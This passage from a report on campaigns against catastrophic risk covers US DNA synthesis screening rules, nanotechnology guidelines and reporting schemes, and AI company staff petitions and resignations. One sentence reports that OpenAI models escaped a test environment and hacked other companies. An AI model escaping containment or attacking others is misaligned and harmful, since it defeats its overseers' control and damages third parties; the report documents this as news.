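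President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025, nine days after the purchasing rule was due to take effect. The order also dealt with dangerous gain-of-function research, which could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. A separate White House policy on high-risk research followed in July 2026, described in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

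The executive order gave officials until August 2025 to revise or replace the screening framework, but they missed the deadline by 15 months. Epstein and colleagues treat the funding requirement as overridden in the meantime, and in June 2026 they still called the way forward uncertain.

The replacement came out on 5 November 2026 and is due to take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the checks and penalties it adds to the purchasing rule, which remains in place. Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more chemical letters through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will run its own tests of screening services and suppliers. New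 benchtop machines must block any job that a verified service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

Buyers who break the rule can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise what their laboratories buy. HHS will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

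In the terms of the example, the policy makes exposure more likely and its consequences worse. But NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubts that the funding is assured. He still regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*. In the same article, Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy but finds some of its wording too vague.

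### Sellers with no federally funded customers

The new policy does not affect a company that sells only to private laboratories. Such a company has no funded customers to lose, so screening would only add to its costs. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may choose to screen everybody, but they don't have to.

Closing that gap in the United States would take a law. U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require the Commerce Department to write binding screening rules. Companies could face fines of up to $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. A House bill with a similar aim, introduced on 31 August, was still in committee when PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* was last updated. In July, the House passed a narrower bill, the Nucleic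 Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which supports work on technical standards. Bills not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and NTI is already asking the next Congress to pass a combined version.

Many of the companies that a mandatory screening law would regulate want one. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that leaders of American DNA makers signed an open letter for compulsory screening in June 2026, alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. A DNA maker that already screens orders would pay little extra under a law, while its cheaper rivals would have to start paying for screening. The AI companies would bear none of the cost, although part of the reason for the letter is that their models might give an attacker useful skills.

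The signatories can be self-interested and still be right. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the US think tank AEI, argues that a mandate would make screening more cost-effective, because every competitor would bear the cost and larger volumes would spread it. It cites a cost-benefit analysis of compulsory screening in Britain as a benchmark. Hopkins, who also favours enforceable requirements, warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. Large suppliers could, for instance, press for paperwork that small competitors cannot afford.

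Britain's own policy has so far been less strict. In October 2024 the government published voluntary guidance that asks suppliers to screen orders and customers to buy from suppliers that do.

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act on 16 December 2025. Most of the proposal is meant to make Europe's biotechnology industry more competitive, but it includes screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The Commission justified these duties partly on the grounds that national rules differ or do not exist. The duties would become law only if the European Parliament and the member states approve them.

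American purchasing rules may change what companies do abroad, because foreign suppliers have to meet American standards to sell to American universities. A German firm has already adopted a better screening tool for this reason. Hopkins thinks this incentive could spread screening around the world without a treaty.

### How far screening has changed the risk

Some suppliers have responded publicly to the purchasing rule. Molecular Assemblies declared that it followed the 2024 framework in its *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, which begins by stating that federally funded customers need such a supplier. Eurofins Genomics told its customers about the requirement and its timetable. These announcements do not prove that either company began to check orders more carefully. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) says many leading US biotechnology firms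 already meet the standards in the Senate bill, so for those firms the purchasing rule may mostly have added paperwork. The rule probably changed conduct most among suppliers that had screened badly or not at all, but least is known about those suppliers.

Outsiders also have trouble telling good screening from bad. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* attributes uneven practice to gaps in existing guidelines and standards. Even specialists disagree about which sequences are dangerous. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes how an IGSC working group had four developers of screening tools examine sequences from the same controlled organisms to build a common test set. Without an agreed test, outsiders cannot easily verify a supplier's statement that it screens. NIST's inspections could produce the first systematic evidence.

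The industry norm has lasted better than the government's rules. The IGSC's protocol has been in use since 2009 and was updated in 2017, even though falling DNA prices have made screening harder to afford. The status of the first government purchasing rule became uncertain almost immediately. The second is executive policy, so a later president could withdraw it more easily than a statute could be repealed.

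Screening addresses catastrophic risk more directly than most of what campaigners ask of companies, because it is meant to keep the material for a pandemic virus away from people who would misuse it. But it covers only one route to a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, also quoted by 王, points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. The new policy also exempts the many benchtop machines already in use, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic too.

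The other difficulty is that a refused customer can try another supplier. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio set two targets for 2030 that would make this harder. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through. The US government's public list of approved suppliers will help honest buyers, but it could make it harder to keep this information from attackers.

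## Nanotechnology: a moratorium call and voluntary reporting

Screening works because a DNA maker can refuse to sell, but molecular nanotechnology still has no sellers or developers to pressure. Since 1999, engineers and campaigners have tried to set limits for whoever might build its machines. Governments have asked manufacturers of much simpler nanomaterials to report what they make, and only these reporting schemes have produced comparable figures.

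### Two technologies with one name

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed molecular nanotechnology, also called molecular manufacturing, in the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Machines that Drexler called "assemblers" would position individual molecules and bond them into almost any structure, including another assembler. If each machine took an hour to make a copy, one would become almost 17 million in a day, given enough energy and raw material. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004), a collection of US workshop papers, describes the outcome known as grey goo, in which swarming machines cover the earth.

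The nanomaterials on sale today cannot copy themselves, though a particle in a sunscreen might harm the person wearing it. These materials consist of particles smaller than 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a size at which familiar substances can behave differently. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, explains that people may inhale such particles or absorb them through the skin, and that some may pass from the blood into the brain. Jacobstein expected ordinary workplace and environmental rules to handle these risks once regulators took particle size into account.

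### Joy's call to stop, and Drexler's second thoughts

The idea of grey goo reached a wide public in April 2000, when *Wired* published an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He wanted scientists to give up all research on self-replicating technologies, a policy that became known as relinquishment. The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama later made similar calls.

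Joy and Kemp disagree about who poses the danger. Kemp blames a few powerful institutions, whereas Joy, in press coverage that IATP republished, warned of accidents and abuses "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". If Joy was right, pressure on a few large developers would achieve little, and relinquishment would have to apply to everyone.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, thought that impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) called the technologies inevitable and proposed ethical guidelines and oversight instead. Jacobstein later objected that even a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. Governments can guard uranium because it is scarce, but molecular machines could be made of carbon, which is everywhere.

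This argument is good for a mature technology but weaker for one still being developed. The first working systems would probably need expensive laboratories and many specialists. Restraint by a few well-funded groups could therefore delay everyone else, because Jacobstein's 0.01% would have to do the difficult research themselves.

Drexler had come to see the grey goo scenario as a distraction. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing does not need self-copying machines, and that a factory of specialised machines would be simpler and more efficient. Jacobstein compares a machine taken out of such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that fear of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from serious issues such as strategic competition.

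Self-replicating machines remained a possible weapon. Jacobstein, whose text Drexler reviewed, thought a sophisticated group could build them deliberately, though with considerable difficulty. Choosing a safer design can prevent an accident, but it does not stop someone else from building a dangerous machine.

### Guidelines for future developers

The guidelines Jacobstein was revising came from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology. Twelve people, including Drexler, met in Monterey, California, to draft rules for molecular nanotechnology in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay. Their central rule was that nobody should build a replicator that could copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

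They also listed ways for engineers to meet it. One was to build machines that carry no instructions and depend on encrypted ones sent from outside. Another was to make machines need a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature, much as the biologists at Asilomar wanted bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Joy joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.

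The group hoped that organisations paying for nanotechnology research would adopt the guidelines. Jim Von Ehr, head of Zyvex, a company interested in molecular manufacturing, welcomed them in the Foresight Institute's launch announcement. But Jacobstein admits that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult", and cites no developer that changed a design or dropped a project because of the guidelines. By 2006 they had become scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments would rate their own compliance from 0 to 5, with no way for outsiders to check the scores.

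Jacobstein's precedent was the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, which privately funded researchers continued to follow voluntarily. The comparison is too generous, because Foresight had no grants to withhold, whereas NIH could withhold money from most of the laboratories in its field. NIH's rules also covered experiments that people were already doing, while Foresight's covered work that nobody was doing.

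### The ETC Group asks for a halt

The first serious outside pressure came from the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation that had fought genetically modified crops. In January 2003 it published *The Big Down*, an 80-page critique of nanotechnology. The group's director, Pat Mooney, complained that the technology was developing in "an almost-total political and regulatory vacuum".

According to Semiconductor Digest (2003), the ETC Group wanted all research on molecular manufacturing to stop, and repeated an earlier call for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. No company had a molecular manufacturing product, so stopping that research would have cost companies almost nothing. The moratorium would have cost them a great deal, and the group had no way to penalise a company that refused.

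The case for the nanomaterials moratorium rested on a gap in the rules. Regulators did not test nanoparticles of a substance if they had approved it in larger pieces. In April, ETC Group (2003) pointed out that sunscreens and cosmetics already contained nanoparticles.

Some nanotechnologists took this seriously. Kevin Ausman, who helped run a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, told the Taipei Times (2003) that ETC was the first non-scientific group to address the toxicity of nanomaterials. But he was dismayed that it had mixed the subject with science fiction. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix had co-founded, objected on Nanotechnology Now that a worldwide ban on molecular nanotechnology would drive research underground and might create a black market.

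In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's leading academies for science and engineering, published a study for the UK government. They rejected a moratorium and judged self-replicating machines too remote to concern regulators. But they were concerned about toxicity and recommended that the law treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, which would have closed much of the gap the campaigners had complained about.

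The campaigners disagreed that the risk of self-replication could be dismissed. In ETC Group's reply (2004), Jim Thomas argued that nanotechnology and biotechnology were already converging on hybrids of machine and organism. His argument has held up better than the grey goo scenario, because mirror life, the self-replicating danger that now worries many scientists, would come from biology.

No government imposed either moratorium. ETC may have helped to put toxicity on the agenda, as Ausman's remark suggests, but the academies had their own scientific reasons to study it. The government was slow to act on their advice. In their *Response to CST two-year review of progress on Government actions* (2006), the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering expressed "disappointment and concern" at how little the government had done.

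### What companies reported when they had a choice

In September 2006, Britain's environment department, Defra, had begun a gentler approach, a two-year voluntary scheme that asked companies and researchers to submit what they knew about the properties and toxicity of their nanomaterials. A minister said it was critical that as many as possible take part, and the head of the industry's association praised the scheme, according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*.

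Defra's voluntary reporting scheme received few submissions. Bergeson (2008), in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, counted nine after 20 months, seven from industry and two from universities. Defra paid for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies it was trying to reach. The total had risen to eleven by the next quarterly report.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began a similar programme in January 2008. It estimated that about 600 American firms made or used nanomaterials and expected 25–50% of them, or 150 to 300 firms, to join, according to WilmerHale's *US EPA Asks Nanomaterial Firms to Submit Hazard and Exposure Data* (2008). EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations directly. Sixteen companies and associations had reported by the July deadline, and 29 by December, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials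 Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). Only four agreed to help develop new test data.

Since 2013, France has required anyone who makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year to declare it. Foreign suppliers have no such duty, but some file declarations to help their French customers. The figures for 2013 and 2025 come from the register's official annual study, *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026).

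| Scheme | Participation | Who reported | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, from 2006 to mid-2008 | Voluntary | Companies and universities | 11 submissions |
| US, January to December 2008 | Voluntary | 29 companies and trade associations | 123 materials, based on 58 chemicals |
| France, 2013 | Compulsory | 670 French and 59 foreign organisations | 3,409 declarations, covering 243 chemicals |
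| France, 2025 | Compulsory | 1,092 French and 103 foreign organisations | 9,799 declarations (9,051 of them French), covering 222 chemicals |

The number of declarations exaggerates the contrast. Most French declarants are distributors, so the same material can be declared many times on its way to the last professional user. More than nine in ten declarations in 2025 reused data that a supplier had already entered. The French scheme also started five years after the American one, when more products may have been on sale. The number of chemicals is a fairer measure. France's first year of declarations covered about four times as many chemicals as the American programme, from a much smaller economy.

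The yielding model fits the voluntary schemes well. Reporting took staff time and might reveal commercial secrets or attract a regulator's attention, while companies faced no penalty for ignoring the request. Even a small burden was therefore enough to keep most firms from reporting.

EPA still called its programme successful, while conceding that many gaps in the safety data remained. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) estimated that the programme covered under 10% of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials probably in commercial production. EPA instead counted chemicals, and one chemical can come in many nanoscale forms. Of the 91 chemicals it identified that companies were probably selling at that scale, participants had reported 28, but only 15 as commercial products and the rest as research materials.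 Very few submissions included a toxicity study, the information EPA most needed.

### What the French register changed

The French law clearly changed what companies disclosed, since similar firms had mostly stayed silent when Britain and the United States asked them to report voluntarily. The effect has lasted thirteen years, although the number of French organisations reporting has fallen by about a quarter since 2014.

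*Nanomaterials*, an assessment by ANSES, the French agency that runs the register, found after the register's first eight years that poor or missing data made it hard to trace materials and limited health agencies' use of the data. Since 2022, manufacturers and importers have been unable to answer certain questions with "information unavailable". Some entries are still useless. For example, declarants have typed "Xxxxx" and "4675" when asked what kind of article their material went into.

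Public health bodies have used the data, for instance to study building workers' exposure to titanium dioxide. The authorities can also demand toxicity and exposure data from declarants but have never done so in thirteen years, so a company can comply fully without making a safer product.

This is the best-measured success in nanotechnology, but it concerns the half of the field that matters least for existential risk. The materials that France makes and imports in the largest quantities include carbon black, silica and calcium carbonate. These may harm the lungs of people who work with them, but they could not plausibly cause a global disaster.

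### Rules without a developer

In 2006 Jacobstein thought molecular manufacturing might take more than a decade to develop. Twenty years later, nobody has built a working system. Physicists have been able to move single atoms across a surface since 1989, and some laboratories can now pattern silicon with atomic precision, but these abilities are still far from a programmable factory that makes finished products. Academic interest in molecular manufacturing has dwindled, while ordinary nanomaterials have become a billion-dollar business.

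Foresight's guidelines address a catastrophic risk, but nobody has yet been able to break them, so the absence of runaway machines is not evidence that the guidelines worked. There is better evidence that the warning about mirror life had an effect, because some of its signatories gave up work they had been funded to do.

One benefit of writing rules early was time to think about design. If Drexler and Phoenix are right that a factory of specialised machines is both safer and cheaper, a developer has no commercial reason to build a replicator. In the yielding model, *C* then falls to zero or below, so developers would choose the safer design without the threat of a penalty. The claim remains theoretical, and an engineer building such a factory might find otherwise. Mistakes were also easy to correct, because no company had invested in the design that the rules discouraged.

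This case cannot show whether developers would keep such rules once breaking them became profitable, or whether rivals would take over work that one developer refused. The reporting schemes offer only indirect evidence. EPA asked companies for information they already had, and fewer than 5% of the firms it believed to be in the business supplied any. This low response is discouraging for voluntary commitments generally, including AI companies' safety promises. But a company gains little by giving data to a regulator, whereas one that built a self-replicating machine would have its own reasons to fear losing control of it.

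## Staff of AI companies: petitions, refusals and resignations

An AI company that ignores its own researchers may lose people it cannot easily replace, whereas a maker of nanomaterials lost nothing by ignoring a regulator's questionnaire. Since 2018, some researchers at AI companies have tried to use this leverage to change what their employers build and whom they sell it to.

### Where staff power comes from

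*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reviews six years of campaigning by AI researchers and engineers and attributes their successes to their shared culture and the scarcity of AI talent.

The argument about culture borrows from political science the idea of an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about how their subject works, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Nuclear strategists formed one before the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Such experts are most persuasive when an issue is new and uncertain, they can reach the people who decide, and they are more united than their opponents. AI researchers went to the same few conferences and published on the same free websites. In April 2018, 50 of them announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because one of its centres was working with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified it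 would not work on autonomous weapons.

The argument about talent comes from labour economics, where bargaining power is the ability to impose losses on the other side if it refuses to agree. In 2018 AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, a sign that companies could not find enough of them. A company that fell out with its specialists could not keep operating with only a few of them. In the yielding model, the threat of resignations gave the company a large *L*. Google was also more exposed than a firm like Palantir, a defence and data contractor with a few large clients, because Google depends on the public's goodwill.

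Belfield saw weaknesses too. Few of these workers belonged to a union, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements that could silence them even after they left. Universities were training more specialists, which might make workers easier to replace and less united. Belfield chose the cases to illustrate what activism could do, so they are a poor guide to how often it works.

### Project Maven and the protests that followed

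In March 2018 Google's staff and the public learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. In October it also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

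Google clearly changed its conduct over Maven, and staff pressure is by far the most likely reason, since the company gave way within about two months of the letter. The change lasted several years. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* reports that in early 2025 Google removed a section of its AI policy that had ruled out uses "likely to cause harm". In 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful use".

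The effect on risk was much smaller, because Palantir took over the Maven contract and because a programme for analysing drone footage had little to do with human extinction. In an appendix, Belfield describes AI staff as a veto player, meaning that military use of AI can't spread without their agreement. But Google's staff could veto only Google's part in it, and the Pentagon later used Maven to run Anthropic's models in classified settings.

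Google employees soon opposed another project, a censored search engine for China. Two of them complained in an email that stopping one bad project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

Protesting also became riskier for employees. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon had signed with the Israeli government in 2021. The protests did not change Google's policy.

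Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and staff at two rivals tried to stop their employers from taking its place. Nearly 1,000 people at Google and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter declaring "We Will Not Be Divided", which TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes. This approach was sensible because the Pentagon would have had few alternatives if all the leading developers had refused. More than 600 Google employees later asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI out of all classified work.

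Neither letter succeeded. Google, OpenAI and five other companies signed agreements with the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

That spring, staff at Google DeepMind in Britain voted to unionise, the first at a frontier AI developer to do so. Lovely, citing reporting in *The Guardian*, writes that they wanted Google to promise not to develop technology meant mainly to cause harm, to set up an independent ethics body, and to let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. If Google refused, they might hold "research strikes", in which staff would stop doing work likely to improve products such as the Gemini models but make enough minor updates that managers would not notice.

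A strike that managers cannot detect is hard to punish, but it puts little pressure on them unless the organisers announce it. Once they do, managers will start looking for the strikers. The vote itself won none of the three demands, though it gave staff a better way to pursue them than another open letter.

These cases fit only part of Belfield's account. Leading researchers did not become less scarce, and Lovely writes of billion-dollar pay packages for them. If scarcity were enough to give staff influence, Google's staff should have won more in 2026 than in 2018.

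I suspect the main difference was the cost of saying no.

Google gave up one contract in 2018, but in 2026 the government responded to Anthropic's refusal by labelling the company a supply chain risk, a label it had previously given only to firms tied to adversaries, so *C* in the yielding model had grown. The protest at Google was also smaller, with only about a third as many signatories as in 2018, although the company had far more employees. Signing a petition puts pressure on a company only if the signatory might leave, which very high pay discourages. The employees a company most needs to keep may not be the ones protesting.

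### What Pacing the Frontier asked for

Staff of several AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. The staff asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

They did not ask anybody to slow down immediately. They argued that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Society might need more time, they reasoned, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces their reasoning in full.

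Some reporters misstated what the signatories wanted. CNN's Hadas Gold wrote that they had urged the government to slow AI development. In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) correctly explained that they wanted the option of slowing it to be available later. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause".

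The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list, shows that 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. Of the 1,134, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

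Most staff did not sign. About 10% had signed at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, according to a count that thezvi quotes. It was made that evening, with slightly higher totals, and based staff numbers on how many people list each company as their employer on LinkedIn. These shares are rough, and DeepMind's is probably too high because some of Google's signatories work outside DeepMind. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, was absent.

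Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

*Pacing the Frontier* therefore differs greatly from Maven. The signatories' employers already agreed with them. Their request was to the US government, which they could not pressure by threatening to resign because it did not employ them. Of Belfield's two sources of power, they could use only their standing as experts. The endorsements also did not require either company to do anything until the tools existed. Still, the companies were supporting a measure that would apply to all of them, which is the kind that substitution is least likely to undo.

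### The critics and the government's response

Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligent AI, welcomed the statement as progress but found it too weak. He objected that the phrase "security measures" made the problem sound manageable by ordinary means, when such measures would be useless against self-improving machines. He argued that the signatories should have said that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. thezvi agreed with much of this but thought the word "stop" would have lost them many signatures.

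Tim Fist, another commentator whom thezvi discusses, pointed out that *Pacing the Frontier* neither specifies what the tools would be nor offers evidence likely to convince legislators. An official who agreed with all of it would still have to work out what to build. By contrast, the biologists who warned about mirror life named the steps they wanted to block, so funders knew what to refuse.

One of thezvi's readers doubted that open letters would sway governments. The reader argued that such letters work when staff put pressure on their own managers, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 to get Altman reinstated, and that Washington was unlikely to hand control of a military technology to international bodies. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that credible public statements make it politically easier for officials to act.

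So far, the sceptical reader has been closer to the truth. On 11 September Amodei said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed. Two days later President Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen", though he allowed that some guardrails were possible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that the administration sees AI as a contest with China, and describes Congress as divided and inactive. By late September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) had contrasted Trump's position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

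On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and promised the same day never to stifle the technology. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

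The accord contains no means of pacing development across companies or countries. The United States and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. That agreement is closer than the accord to what the signatories wanted, but there is no evidence that they caused it, and Trump said he had not wanted to do much with China because the United States was ahead.

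The companies went further than the government. On 11 September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would match this. On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. The halt was a change of conduct, while the evaluators' access was still a promise. It is difficult to credit the petition with either, because the July hacking incident had alarmed the companies' leaders directly, and the most widely read resignation in the industry's history had also come in between.

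### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving the company. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

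The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He left the industry and called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating how powerful the company's technology was.

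Colleagues who stayed publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements since 2023, and considered this public support one of the things that set Coxon's departure apart.

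Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026) complained that he had failed to say what anybody should do about the danger. That omission matters for his influence on Anthropic as well as on the public. A developer yields to avoid a penalty, but Coxon had already resigned before asking for anything, and Anthropic could not have got him back by changing a policy.

A resignation can still work indirectly, by alarming the public or encouraging colleagues to threaten to leave. Amodei called for a slowdown three days after Coxon's post, but he was repeating Anthropic's position. The company had called for a coordinated way to pause AI development in June and had endorsed the petition in July. At most, Coxon may have affected the timing of Amodei's call and the new promise about evaluators.

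Other staff had complained that they were not free to speak out as Coxon did. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter, six of them anonymously, protesting that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. The Hill reported that they asked companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and to drop agreements that ban criticism about risk. If only insiders know about a danger, their silence lowers *p*, the chance that a company faces consequences for ignoring it.

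### Whether to stay or leave

Coxon's request that colleagues rethink their work raised the question of whether people who worry about safety should stay at these companies. In a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, advised researchers to "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose results they disagreed with, because researchers were scarce.

Employees who resign deprive a developer of their skilled work and are freer to speak, subject to any non-disclosure agreement. They also escape the temptation to compromise. Lovely suggests that Hassabis may have given up his opposition to military work to keep a say in how AI develops, though Hassabis denied this and cited a more dangerous world.

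The main argument for staying is that if the people most worried about safety left, they would be replaced by people who worry less, or by nobody. Insiders can test models before release and see problems that the public cannot. They can also organise, and a union needs members who still work at the company. Hubinger's support for Coxon carried weight partly because it came from someone still in charge of safety work at Anthropic.

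The case for leaving seems strongest for researchers who make models more capable. Coxon did this work, so his departure took effort away from the activity he considered dangerous, and by leaving the industry he avoided handing that effort to a rival. If a researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour in unreleased models leaves, that could remove a safeguard while development continues. Such researchers may be able to do similar work at a university or an evaluator, but with less access to the newest models. However, safety staff should also ask whether their presence makes a reckless company look careful.

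An employee who resigns alone has little bargaining power. A group that threatens to resign unless the company meets a specific demand has far more, because the company can still keep them by agreeing. OpenAI's employees used such a threat in 2023 to restore their chief executive. No group of comparable size is known to have used one to win a safety measure.

### Whether staff power is running out

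Lovely thinks that AI workers are near the peak of their power and should use it soon. Companies depend on researchers to train better models, but the researchers are trying to build AI that can do AI research. If they succeed, companies will be able to replace their scarcest employees with AI, and a threat to resign will lose its force. thezvi also expects staff to lose leverage over time.

This automation has started. Anthropic said in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code. But partial automation could give the remaining staff more power for a while. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and AI takes over the work of 900. The other 100 do work that AI cannot yet do and that everything else depends on. If 20 of them walked out, the company would lose 20% of the people whose work limits its progress, whereas before automation it would have lost 2% of its researchers.

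That advantage would be fragile. Managers can choose 100 people for loyalty more easily than 1,000, and can pay them more to stay. The other 900 have already lost their leverage, and the last 100 will lose theirs once AI can do the remaining tasks.

Automation does not explain the staff's defeats so far. Google fired its protesters in 2024, when AI could do little research by itself, and it signed the Pentagon agreement while still competing fiercely for researchers. Lovely's forecast therefore mostly concerns future disputes, and its timing is uncertain. Lovely expected AI research to be fully automated later than the end of 2026. Lovely also doubts that staff, even at the peak of their influence, could turn their employers away from the goal of automating human work, although they might stop a particular contract.

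Staff's knowledge of what happens inside the company would give them influence for longer than their labour would. A witness can inform a regulator or a journalist even if the company no longer needs their work. But a company that employs fewer researchers has fewer potential witnesses.

Employees who expect to lose their leverage have good reason to use it now to win protections that will outlast it, such as the right to refuse certain work, which DeepMind's staff want. DeepMind's founders tried something like this when they sold the company to Google in 2014. According to Lovely, they turned down a Facebook offer that would have paid them twice as much because Google agreed to an independent ethics board and a ban on military use. The board met once, in 2015, and the ban lasted about a decade.

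## Public campaigns against AI companies

Members of the public can't go on strike against an AI company, and many use its products for free, so campaigners have instead tried to influence the companies through publicity and politicians. The campaigners' demands range from a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence.

### Three public statements

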